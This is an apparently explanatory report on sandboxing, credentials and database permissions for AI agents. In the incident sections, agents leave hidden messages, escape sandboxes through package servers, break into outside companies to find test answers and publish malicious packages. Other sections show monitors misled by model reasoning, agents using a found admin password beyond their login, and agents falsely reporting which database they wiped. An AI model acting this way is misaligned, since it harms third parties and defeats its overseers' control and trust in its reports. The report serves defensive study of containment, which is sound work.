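| Codex, cloud | A container that OpenAI manages | Inside the container | On during setup, then off |
| Cursor, on the user's machine | On | Project and temporary folders | Only hosts on the user's list and on Cursor's own list of registries and developer sites |
| GitHub Copilot, cloud agent | GitHub's build environment, with a firewall | Inside that environment | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list, mostly package sources |

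Claude Code is the only one of these that starts without a sandbox. If the user turns the sandbox on but it can't start, Claude Code runs commands unconfined unless the user has changed another setting. The sandbox covers only shell commands, not the agent's built-in file tools or any outside tool servers, a gap similar to the one in GitHub's firewall. Anthropic therefore says the built-in sandbox is not sufficient for fully unattended runs. For those, it recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program that Anthropic publishes.

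An agent can also get out of some sandboxes by asking to rerun a failed command outside them, and an agent that tries to work around every "permission denied" error will ask often. In Claude Code, the model may request such a retry when a command fails inside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the user or a classifier reviews the request, but a rule that already allows the command approves the retry without a prompt. Users can disable these retries with one setting. Cursor also allows a second attempt outside its sandbox, which a classifier reviews. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) reports that Cursor made this kind of review its default in June 2026, and that its documentation describes allowlists and the classifier as best-effort guardrails.

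Sandboxing an agent reduces the number of permission prompts a person has to answer, which makes the person more likely to read each one. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in internal use.

### Permitted calls with valid credentials

Researchers have found weaknesses in sandboxes and in most of the command denylists they tested. Anthropic has seen its own models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and in some laboratory evaluations in 2026, agents reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. Even when a sandbox works perfectly, an agent inside it may still be able to delete production.

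Cursor's built-in list of allowed hosts includes `*.googleapis.com`. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* explains that this entry lets the agent call Google Cloud's services, which a lot of development work requires. Requests to delete a Google Cloud database also go to hosts that match this entry. Like Claude Code's sandbox, Cursor's lets commands read files outside the project by default, and those files can include cloud credentials. A sandboxed command could therefore read a valid Google Cloud credential from the disk and use it to delete a production database. Because the request is encrypted, a network filter that doesn't decrypt it can't distinguish it from a request to list the servers in staging.

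The PocketOS deletion was also a single authenticated request to the company's hosting provider. An allowlist would have stopped it only if the agent never needed to contact that provider, which is unlikely for an agent that works on a staging environment hosted there.

Decrypting the traffic would help only a little. The request would show a volume ID, but the proxy would need a list of which IDs belong to production. Somebody could maintain such a list for every cloud service the team uses, but people make mistakes in policies too. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the surveyed papers assumes an honest policy author and does not address errors in the policy.

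A more general problem, according to Rashidi, is that these mechanisms check whether an agent may take a kind of action but can't check whether anyone wants that action now. One study in the survey measured how often agents did more than their task required, using 500 harmless scenarios and about 7,500 runs. When the researchers removed the sentence stating the authorised scope from the prompt, Claude Code's rate of extra actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The scenarios were built for the study, so the rate in ordinary work may be quite different. But the extra actions were all within the agent's permissions, so a sandbox with the same permissions would have allowed them all.

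Narrower permissions complement a sandbox because, of the two, only permissions can still limit a request that has already left the sandbox. It is hard to say how much each contributes because none of the five isolation papers and six access-control papers in Rashidi's survey compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark.

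## Checking that a sealed environment is sealed: the laboratory incidents of 2026

A sandbox only helps if it blocks what its owner thinks it blocks. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, each found that agents they were testing had attacked real organisations over the internet. All three run such tests routinely and had put the agents in environments meant to contain them.

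Most of the tests measured hacking ability. In a typical one, a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to break into a made-up company's machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The testers switch off the filters that stop released models from helping with attacks, to see what the model can do without them. These agents therefore put much more strain on an environment than an agent that adds a column to a table. But any team could make some of the same mistakes in setting up an environment.

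### OpenAI: agents that broke through

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The environment had no direct internet access, but agents could install software packages from an internal server that fetched them from the internet. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet themselves. An allowlist that lets `npm install` work makes much the same exception to the environment's isolation.

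The agents were looking for answers to the test, ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the agents behind the incident were mostly stuck on those. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions and broke in to get them. Most already had the correct flag by then, but they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

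OpenAI had early warnings. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on the package server on 12 May, and one got online on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed signs of both in late May. In early July the agents' traffic took the server down. Security staff closed a known hole and rebuilt the server, and the evaluations resumed, but the people leading that response did not know how significant the messages were. Agents were online again by 8 July and running commands at Hugging Face by 11 July. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and a security alert on 19 July led to the investigation that uncovered these events.

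OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so detecting this breach is an easy test.

### Anthropic: machines that were online all along

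OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that found three incidents across six runs. All three involved environments from an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online without either company knowing.

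Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target shared its name with a real company. In four runs the model got stuck on the exercise, found the real company and broke into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the third incident, an internal research model was still working when its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated company's systems instead.

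The review had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a mistake in the harness kept the abort command from working, and the agent eventually broke into a third party's machine.

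Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic says the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

### AISI: access granted on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, because they needed to download tools and a real attacker would be online too. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer,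 who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

None of these agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved.

Anthropic had similar trouble with live websites in tests unrelated to hacking. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model that submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on randomly chosen pages, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and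 sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier ones, but they are closer to what most people use agents for.

These incidents need different fixes. OpenAI needed a stronger boundary with fewer openings. A simple connection test could have shown Anthropic that its partner's machines were online. No test of the boundary would have helped AISI, because the opening was intentional.

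### How models read the false label

Anthropic's prompts contained a false statement about the environment, and some of the models continued to accept it despite strong evidence against it. Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading the package to the real registry would be wrong. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

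To test whether the model could have known better, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly identified only 1% as such in its written reasoning. The internal research model did better, but it also labelled less of the evidence as real during the run (31%) than when it saw each piece alone (66%).

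The label can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and Mythos 5 still targeted real people. Anthropic also reran the Mythos 5 transcript from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model said that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package that way, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

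Only the internal research model stopped because it concluded that its target was real. It recognised a company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack. Anthropic's July report described this as somewhat encouraging, since the model was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off if Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying the environment was real, and never did if the sentence said the environment was simulated. Whether the model stopped therefore depended on whether it believed the environment was real, and it reached the right conclusion partly by luck.

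Anthropic suggests that training may have taught the models to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. Many training environments are simulations, so the assumption was usually correct during training.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's conduct departs from what its developers intend. By 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both. In the September assessment, the company identifies two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that the July report based its claims about the models' beliefs only on what the models had said. It also maintains that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. These views are compatible, since the models behaved badly but could do damage only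 because somebody had left the connection open. For people who build test environments, the connection is easier to fix than the model's behaviour, and closing it prevents such damage whatever the model believes.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. But it ran simulated tests in software engineering, data engineering and server administration, using tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, the newer Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic designed these tasks to tempt the models, so the rates are a poor guide to behaviour in normal work, but three of the four models sometimes tried to get out without being given a hacking assignment.

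### Other people's production systems

Anthropic ran the evaluations on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. That separation held throughout, as did AISI's. A check only for whether the agents could reach their operator's production systems would have passed both environments, even while the agents were inside other people's systems.

The same could happen to the web shop. Suppose its sandbox has made-up customers, no production passwords and open internet access. The agent cannot delete the shop's database, but it could place a hundred test orders on a supplier's live website or publish the shop's code to a public package registry. The shop's owner has no backup of the supplier's system and can't see its logs, and the supplier doesn't know about the test. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations in its first three incidents and reached two,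 neither of which had noticed anything.

So containment has to cover every system outside the environment, and a list of the operator's own databases and servers is too short.

### Testing the boundary from inside

Anthropic now asks outside testers who run its unreleased models without the usual filters to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally a second sandbox around the first.

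A simpler check could have found the open connections at Irregular. A script could try to contact an outside address and raise an alarm if it got an answer. It would have to run on every machine the agent can reach. The internal research model got online through its target machines, so a check from the agent's own machine might have found nothing wrong.

Deliberate attacks on the boundary are harder to rule out, and a sandbox that passes testing can still fail later. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the July incident. Afterwards it paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and cleared them for restart one by one. Even so, on 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training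 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI's safety case, its argument for why the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The training already penalised this kind of behaviour, but the penalty did not prevent it.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It had already limited the environments' outside connections to a few services, such as logging and authentication, and it set other agents to attack these. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that some agents also escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them. OpenAI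 fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October. Few teams face agents this capable, but tests of a sealed environment should still include connections used only for logs or packages.

### Noticing a crossing

| Incident | First known crossing | When the operator found out | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 26 May | One team in late May, the security team on 19 July | A security alert, in July |
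| Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual outgoing data |

AISI detected its incident by far the fastest, through an alert from general network monitoring that was not designed for evaluations. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic found the false police tip more than two months after Haiku 4.5 sent it, a delay the police department called unacceptable.

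An alert also has to lead to action. In September OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Under rules OpenAI had announced in August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring requires additional computation, estimated at 20% of the model computation being monitored.

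An hour is quick enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes days, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its volume in nine seconds. When a model aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets online, Anthropic's new classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that these blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, though it built them with those incidents in mind.

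Monitors that read the model's reasoning can be misled by it. One that Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation misled the monitor too. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. An alarm on network traffic is less prone to this error because it doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

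Reviewing old transcripts uncovered all four of Anthropic's incidents, though it can't prevent new ones. Where reviewers look matters a great deal. The first review covered runs where Anthropic believed the model could have got online, so it relied on the company's knowledge of its own environments, which had already proved wrong. The second searched the transcripts themselves for traces of internet access.

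### What the prompt can do

Anthropic also advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the environment turns out to be open, while a false claim may mislead the model about everything else it sees. Each prompt should also list what is in scope.

Reminding the model of the scope helps, but the effect fades. When Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

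It may help more to ensure that the agent can finish the task or give up. Several of the incidents involved impossible tasks. In another set of reruns, Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model used the command every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was down. A coding agent in a broken staging environment may need the same option, since otherwise its only options are workarounds.

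### Giving up the live internet

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without any internet access. It has built what it calls an offline world of stored web pages so that agents can still practise browsing. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. AISI wants to keep some live access because its tests are meant to show what a capable attacker could do. It is building finer network controls, and its staff must now justify each decision to grant access.

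Cutting the connection reduces fidelity somewhat. A stored page can show whether an agent finds the right form and fills it in sensibly, but not how the live site would respond, unless somebody builds a working copy of the site. Such copies can break, as Anthropic's practice form may have. The model could reach the live site and submitted the real form, whereas the worst outcome without that connection would have been a failed test.

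## Credentials and database permissions

An agent that repairs a staging environment at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, has to send requests to Railway, and the credential attached to those requests determines what they can do.

A credential stored in one environment gives access to any other environment that accepts it. The provider checks whether a token is valid and what it permits, but it normally doesn't check which folder the token came from or what task the agent is working on.

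### Token scope and expiry

Railway has four levels of access, which Abdelwahab lists from broadest to narrowest. An account token gives access to everything in the account. A workspace token gives access to one workspace and suits a team's release pipeline. A project token gives access to one project, and the user can narrow it to one environment, such as staging. With OAuth, an outside app acts for a user and has only the permissions the user granted.

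The agent that deleted PocketOS's volume used an account token. With a token limited to staging, it could not have deleted a volume in production. But PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and if these were production's domains, a staging token would not have worked and the narrowest suitable token would have covered the production environment. Abdelwahab's description mentions nothing that would have stopped such a token from deleting volumes. Account, workspace and project tokens seem to allow the same operations and differ only in where they work.

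A token can also expire. Railway runs a server that lets AI tools manage projects. The user logs in through a browser and chooses the workspaces and projects, and the tool receives short-lived tokens that are never stored on disk. Expiry protects against forgotten tokens like the one at PocketOS but does little against a mistake made while the token is valid. An agent can still misuse any tool on the server's fixed list in any project the user selected, so Abdelwahab's claim that the list makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

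### Brokers that hold the secret

A broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds a secret and attaches it to the agent's requests. *Caging the Agents* describes a healthcare deployment where an audit of the agents found credentials in shell start-up files, in workspace settings files, and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read. The team gave each agent a broker in a second container next to its own and moved all the credentials there. The agent sends its request to the broker without a key, and the broker adds the key and forwards the request.

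Many programs won't start without a key, so some brokers give them a fake one. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a system in which the sandbox holds only a placeholder. When a request leaves the sandbox, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret if the destination is on a list of allowed hosts. A user can restrict the replacement to the request's headers, which is safer because agents often assemble the body from material they are working on. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy, and Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, does the same for Google's Gemini agents, using "dummy" as the placeholder.

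Placeholders work only if the program sends the secret unchanged. Amazon's cloud tools use the secret to compute a signature for each request, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. Database logins often have the same problem. PostgreSQL's default method lets a client prove it knows the password without sending it, so a team would need a broker that implements the database's protocol.

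Real secrets can get into the sandbox in other ways. Anthropic warns that if the agent uses a stored secret to request a session token, the token comes back in readable form. With some third-party agents in Docker's sandboxes, logging in from inside the sandbox stores the real token there. Docker also makes stored service secrets available to all sandboxes by default, so a key saved for one project will work from the others unless the user restricts it.

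In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. From inside the sandbox, they searched for secrets in the environment variables and in twelve places where credentials are usually stored, and found none. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code had no key. Three services that repeat back whatever they receive returned no key, so the broker wasn't attaching it to requests to the wrong destinations. All 16 checks passed, which is decent evidence that the broker does its basic job, but so few checks, run by the vendor, can't show how well it would withstand an attacker.

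Hiding a secret from an agent doesn't reduce what the agent can do with it. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this in a rough scoring of eight threats, based on their own judgment. The broker cuts the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but it cuts the score for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. If PocketOS had kept its account token in a broker that served Railway's address, the agent would not have seen the token but could still have deleted the volume.

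A broker can reduce an agent's authority if it also checks the agent's requests. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype in which the agent asks for permission to make one kind of call and receives a handle that expires and works only in the current session. The handle specifies a method, a host, a path and the permitted shape of the request's body. The broker rejects any request that doesn't match before it uses the secret. For remote logins, it runs only commands that match an approved template, on a server whose identity it has checked.

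Checking the request body would matter at Railway, where one web address accepts many different operations. A rule based on hosts and paths couldn't distinguish adding a domain from deleting a volume. A rule based on the body could allow the first and block the second, but someone would have to write one for every operation the agent needs.

### Access that has done no harm yet

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* describes three developers on one team who had switched off their agents' approval prompts because the prompts interrupted their work. Their development environments also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE` on production, each deleting a scratch table that its developer had recently made and meant to rebuild. A review found that the developers had authorised the work and that no production data was lost.

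The company did not treat this as a security incident, and most companies would also close the matter there. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* argues that the fault was the standing access, which existed before the agents ran the two commands and remained afterwards. Nothing in the setup distinguished a scratch table from the customer table. Banning those two commands would not fix the fault, because the same access could have led to a different command on another day.

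The argument rests on a distinction between an agent's mandate and its effective authority. The mandate is what the available evidence, such as the user's instructions, tickets and company policy, supports the agent doing. Effective authority is everything the agent can cause with its tools, credentials and network access, except what the controls reliably block. A team should treat a lasting gap between the two like any other vulnerability by recording it, assigning it an owner, and closing the record only after a test confirms that the dangerous action no longer works. The proposed remedy for these developers is read-only access to production by default, temporary write access when a task needs it, and a separate approval before anyone changes the structure of a production database.

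This seems right, because a harmless `DROP TABLE` that ran on production is very good evidence that a harmful one would also have run. The conclusion doesn't depend on how often such access ends badly, which a single case can't show. The records of the case are confidential, and the paper comes from Bluebear Security, which sells security tools for coding agents. Its claim that tracking access this way works better than responding to alerts is still untested. The paper also acknowledges that excessive permissions are a familiar problem.

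### Twenty-two scripted mistakes

Experiments can measure how much it helps to narrow an agent's database permissions. For *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) set up a fictional shop with production and staging data in each database engine they tested. Every fiftieth production record was a marker row flagged as under legal hold. They counted a loss as permanent if marker rows were still missing or altered after they tried the engine's own recovery methods. They registered their hypotheses publicly before the main experiments.

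In the first part, a script with no language model made 22 mistakes on four relational engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. It repeated them under five permission conditions:

- The default login, which is usually an administrator.
- A least-privilege login, built from the vendor's documentation. It can read, add, change and delete rows, but it can't drop tables or change their structure.
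- The default login behind a simple denylist, a filter that blocks statements containing certain patterns.
- The default login behind a stronger denylist.
- The least-privilege login and the stronger denylist together.

Each condition ran once with no preparation for recovery and once with the vendor's minimum backup. SQLite has no user accounts, so the least-privilege conditions didn't apply to it.

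The table shows the cases on the other three engines in which marker rows were permanently lost under the default login with no backup. The last three columns show how many of these losses each condition prevented.

| Mistake | Cases | Least privilege | Stronger denylist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
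| Overwriting many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropping a table with a found administrator login | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Running a staging cleanup on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Using the engine's command to wipe everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Disguising a statement to pass the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping a table inside a transaction, then rolling back | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

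Much of the table follows from the definitions, since a login that can't change table structures will prevent every mistake that does so. The denylist's perfect score on overwritten rows deserves even less weight, because Kaya and colleagues wrote its rules and those mistakes in the same week. The mistakes that weren't prevented are more informative. Least privilege prevented only a quarter of the mass deletions, because an application normally needs permission to delete rows.

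The choice among these four engines hardly mattered. Of the 21 mistakes that applied to at least two of them, 20 ended the same way on every engine they applied to. The exception was dropping a table inside a transaction and then rolling the transaction back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB commit the drop immediately, so the rollback did nothing.

### Live agents on nine engines

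In the second part, small language models worked on the same shop through nine engines. Each agent could run a statement, list the tables or other objects, and file a report, but it had no shell. Of the twelve core tasks, four were ordinary requests, such as marking an order as shipped, and eight contained a hazard that the prompt didn't mention. In one, the agent was told that the disk was 95% full and that it should free space at once. Another asked for a summary of support notes, one of which told "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order and keep quiet about it.

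Four main models attempted each task three times in each of three wordings, for 432 trials per engine and condition. Two other models ran a smaller set. With two extra tasks, the total came to 9,468 trials. The conditions here were the default login and least privilege, without prepared backups.

One of the production tables was a backup copy of the orders. In 215 of the 392 default-login trials with permanent loss, the agents destroyed marker rows only in that copy. Usually they were following a prompt to remove everything not on a list, and the backup was not on the list. The results table therefore counts original rows separately.

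| Engine | Any permanent loss, default | Any permanent loss, least privilege | Original rows lost, default | Original rows lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| SQLite | 67 | n/a | 27 | n/a |
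| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |

The figures are trials out of 432, except that one ClickHouse trial with the default login is missing.

Least privilege eliminated the loss of original rows on Valkey and Kafka but barely changed it on PostgreSQL and MySQL. On Valkey, nearly all of the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted login couldn't use. On Kafka, 12 of the 14 losses came from deleting records or whole topics (Kafka's named streams of records), which the restricted login couldn't do. The other two came from writing a newer record over a marker, which the restricted login could still do, so the absence of Kafka losses under least privilege is partly luck.

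On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the agents mostly lost data through statements that least privilege allows. Of the 21 PostgreSQL trials that lost original rows under least privilege, 11 came from the planted instruction in the support note and 10 from the request to free disk space. In the disk-space task, some agents deleted a table's rows when the restricted login couldn't truncate or drop the table, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. On these engines, least privilege mainly protected the backup copy, which is useful, but the agent shouldn't have had access to that copy.

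The restrictions lowered success on the four ordinary tasks by at most nine percentage points. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models completed only 8% to 26% of these tasks even with the default login, so the study could not have detected a drop there. MongoDB's low losses may also be partly because the models could hardly use it.

The main reason not to apply these rates to other settings is the choice of models. Four had between 8 and 12 billion parameters, the two in the smaller set had 4 and 35 billion, and all six ran in compressed form on a laptop. The study tested no commercial coding agents, which are far more capable and might make fewer mistakes, or more damaging ones. Within the range tested, size made no clear difference. The mechanisms should carry over much better, since PostgreSQL handles a `DELETE` the same way whichever model wrote it.

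The results by engine are also less firm than 432 independent trials would make them, because the trials repeat a dozen tasks and the repeats mostly ended alike. Kaya and colleagues added several of the most interesting analyses after seeing the first results, including the separate count of original rows. Three of their seven registered hypotheses met the standard set in advance, but two did so largely because of how the conditions were built. The third, that attempted damage varies more between engines than between models, became inconclusive for the hazardous tasks after a recount. For permanent loss, the models differed about as much as the engines did, with rates from 3.0% to 16.8% under the default login.

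The three researchers make LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and their team also sells a commercial product. The agents' tool for listing tables came from LibreDB Studio, but it was the same in every condition, so it probably favoured none of them. The researchers published their records and list their scoring errors at length, but they don't report the planned human check of the scoring. They also ran 2,916 trials on MariaDB, Redis and Elasticsearch, which behaved much like MySQL, Valkey and OpenSearch respectively.

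### Staging commands that ran on production

In the scripted part, no permission or denylist condition stopped a cleanup meant for staging from running against production. The cleanup used ordinary statements that delete rows, and the login was allowed to delete rows in production. A denylist can't help much here because a legitimate production task may need the same statement.

Even the least-privilege login covered both staging and production. It limited the kinds of statement an agent could run, whereas this mistake was about the place. The study had no condition with a login for staging alone. Suppose the web shop keeps `shop_test` and `shop_live` on one MySQL server, and the owner creates the agent's login like this:

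`GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON shop_test.* TO 'agent'@'%'`

If the login has no other permissions, the server refuses any statement from it that would read or change `shop_live`. This follows from how permissions work and doesn't need an experiment. The restriction won't help if the agent finds another login or if its task involves production.

An agent can easily end up in the wrong database in Valkey, a fast data store that many applications use for temporary data. One Valkey server holds several numbered databases, and every connection starts in database 0. Kaya and colleagues put production in database 0 and staging in database 1, and told the agents so. To empty staging, an agent had to send `SELECT 1` to switch databases and then `FLUSHDB` to empty the current one. Agents often omitted `SELECT 1`, which left them in the production database.

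Of the 57 Valkey trials with permanent loss under the default login, 38 occurred during staging tasks when the agent wiped data without first switching away from the production database. In 23 of them, the agent used `FLUSHDB` and emptied production only because the connection had started there. In the other 15, it used `FLUSHALL`, which empties every database on the server and would have destroyed production under any layout. On the other eight engines, the same two staging tasks caused no permanent loss of marker rows. Sessions on the SQL engines didn't start inside the production data, so forgetting to switch would have produced an error.

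In at least nine trials, the agent emptied database 0 but reported that it had emptied database 1. Anyone who relied on such a report would have thought that the task had gone well.

Least privilege stopped the wipes, but the agent still confused staging with production. One of the ordinary tasks asked it to delete a few customers from staging. In 24 of 72 Valkey trials across both conditions, it deleted production customers instead. The main results don't show this because the deleted customers weren't marker rows. In one of the least-privilege trials, the agent also denied having changed anything in production.

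The 23 `FLUSHDB` mistakes would have been harmless if production had been in a different numbered database. Since version 9.1, Valkey can also restrict a user to certain databases, and a user with access only to database 1 could not make any of these mistakes. Leaving the default database empty or running staging on a separate server would be simpler still.

### A password in a table

To find out whether a restricted agent would use a stronger login if it found one, Kaya and colleagues put an administrator's name and password in a production settings table. They then asked agents to remove a staging table that their own login couldn't drop. None of the agents used the planted password in 288 trials, but none of them saw it either, so the trials don't show whether they would have held back. In 127 trials, the agent guessed at other logins, such as `admin` or `root`, and the database engines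 rejected every attempt.

Agents did find the password during other tasks. It appeared in an agent's tool output in 106 of the 4,032 least-privilege trials of the four main models, and the agent then used it in 24 of those. Qwen3.5-9B accounts for 20 of the 24 and Gemma-4-12B for the other four. In 23 of the 24, the engine had already rejected something the agent tried. In 18, the task required changing a table's structure, which the agent's own login wasn't allowed to do. The agent looked around, found the password, and made the change as administrator.

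This behaviour is risky even when the user has asked for the change. In two trials, agents used the administrator login to drop a whole MongoDB database and to delete the backup copy on OpenSearch. The count comes from a later analysis, and about one in four is a rough figure for two small models. But PocketOS lost its volume after a similar sequence with a much larger model.

A broker protects only the secrets stored in it, so it wouldn't have prevented this. The planted password was in data the agent was allowed to read. Copies of production data can bring such passwords into a test environment, so a team has to search both the copy and the agent's settings for them.

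### What backups and built-in undo restored

In the scripted part of the study, backups prevented more permanent data loss than any permission or filter. Without preparation, 17 of 21 mistakes made with the default login permanently lost marker rows on PostgreSQL, as did 18 of 21 each on MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the vendor's minimum backup, no mistake caused permanent loss on any of the four databases. These mistakes included the staging cleanup that ran on production, which nothing else in the study stopped.

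The conditions were favourable, since the backup was fresh and nobody had made legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake. PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB can replay a log of later changes up to the moment before the mistake. SQLite has no such log, so restoring a copy of its file would also lose every order placed since the backup. If the script had created a new administrator on MySQL or MariaDB, restoring the application's data left that account in place, because the backup didn't cover user accounts.

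Some database engines can undo certain mistakes without any preparation. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. Under the default login, agents on Cassandra destroyed marker rows in 62 trials, and the snapshots restored all of them. ClickHouse can't undo row deletions, but it keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, which helped reduce the number of trials with losses from 68 to 17. Kaya and colleagues replayed these trials after the first results and attempted the recovery within seconds, whereas a real team might take more than eight minutes to notice a missing table.

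MySQL might have recovered more in this experiment if the server had still had its whole log of changes. MySQL keeps this log by default, but the experiment loaded its data with the log switched off and cleared the log before each trial.

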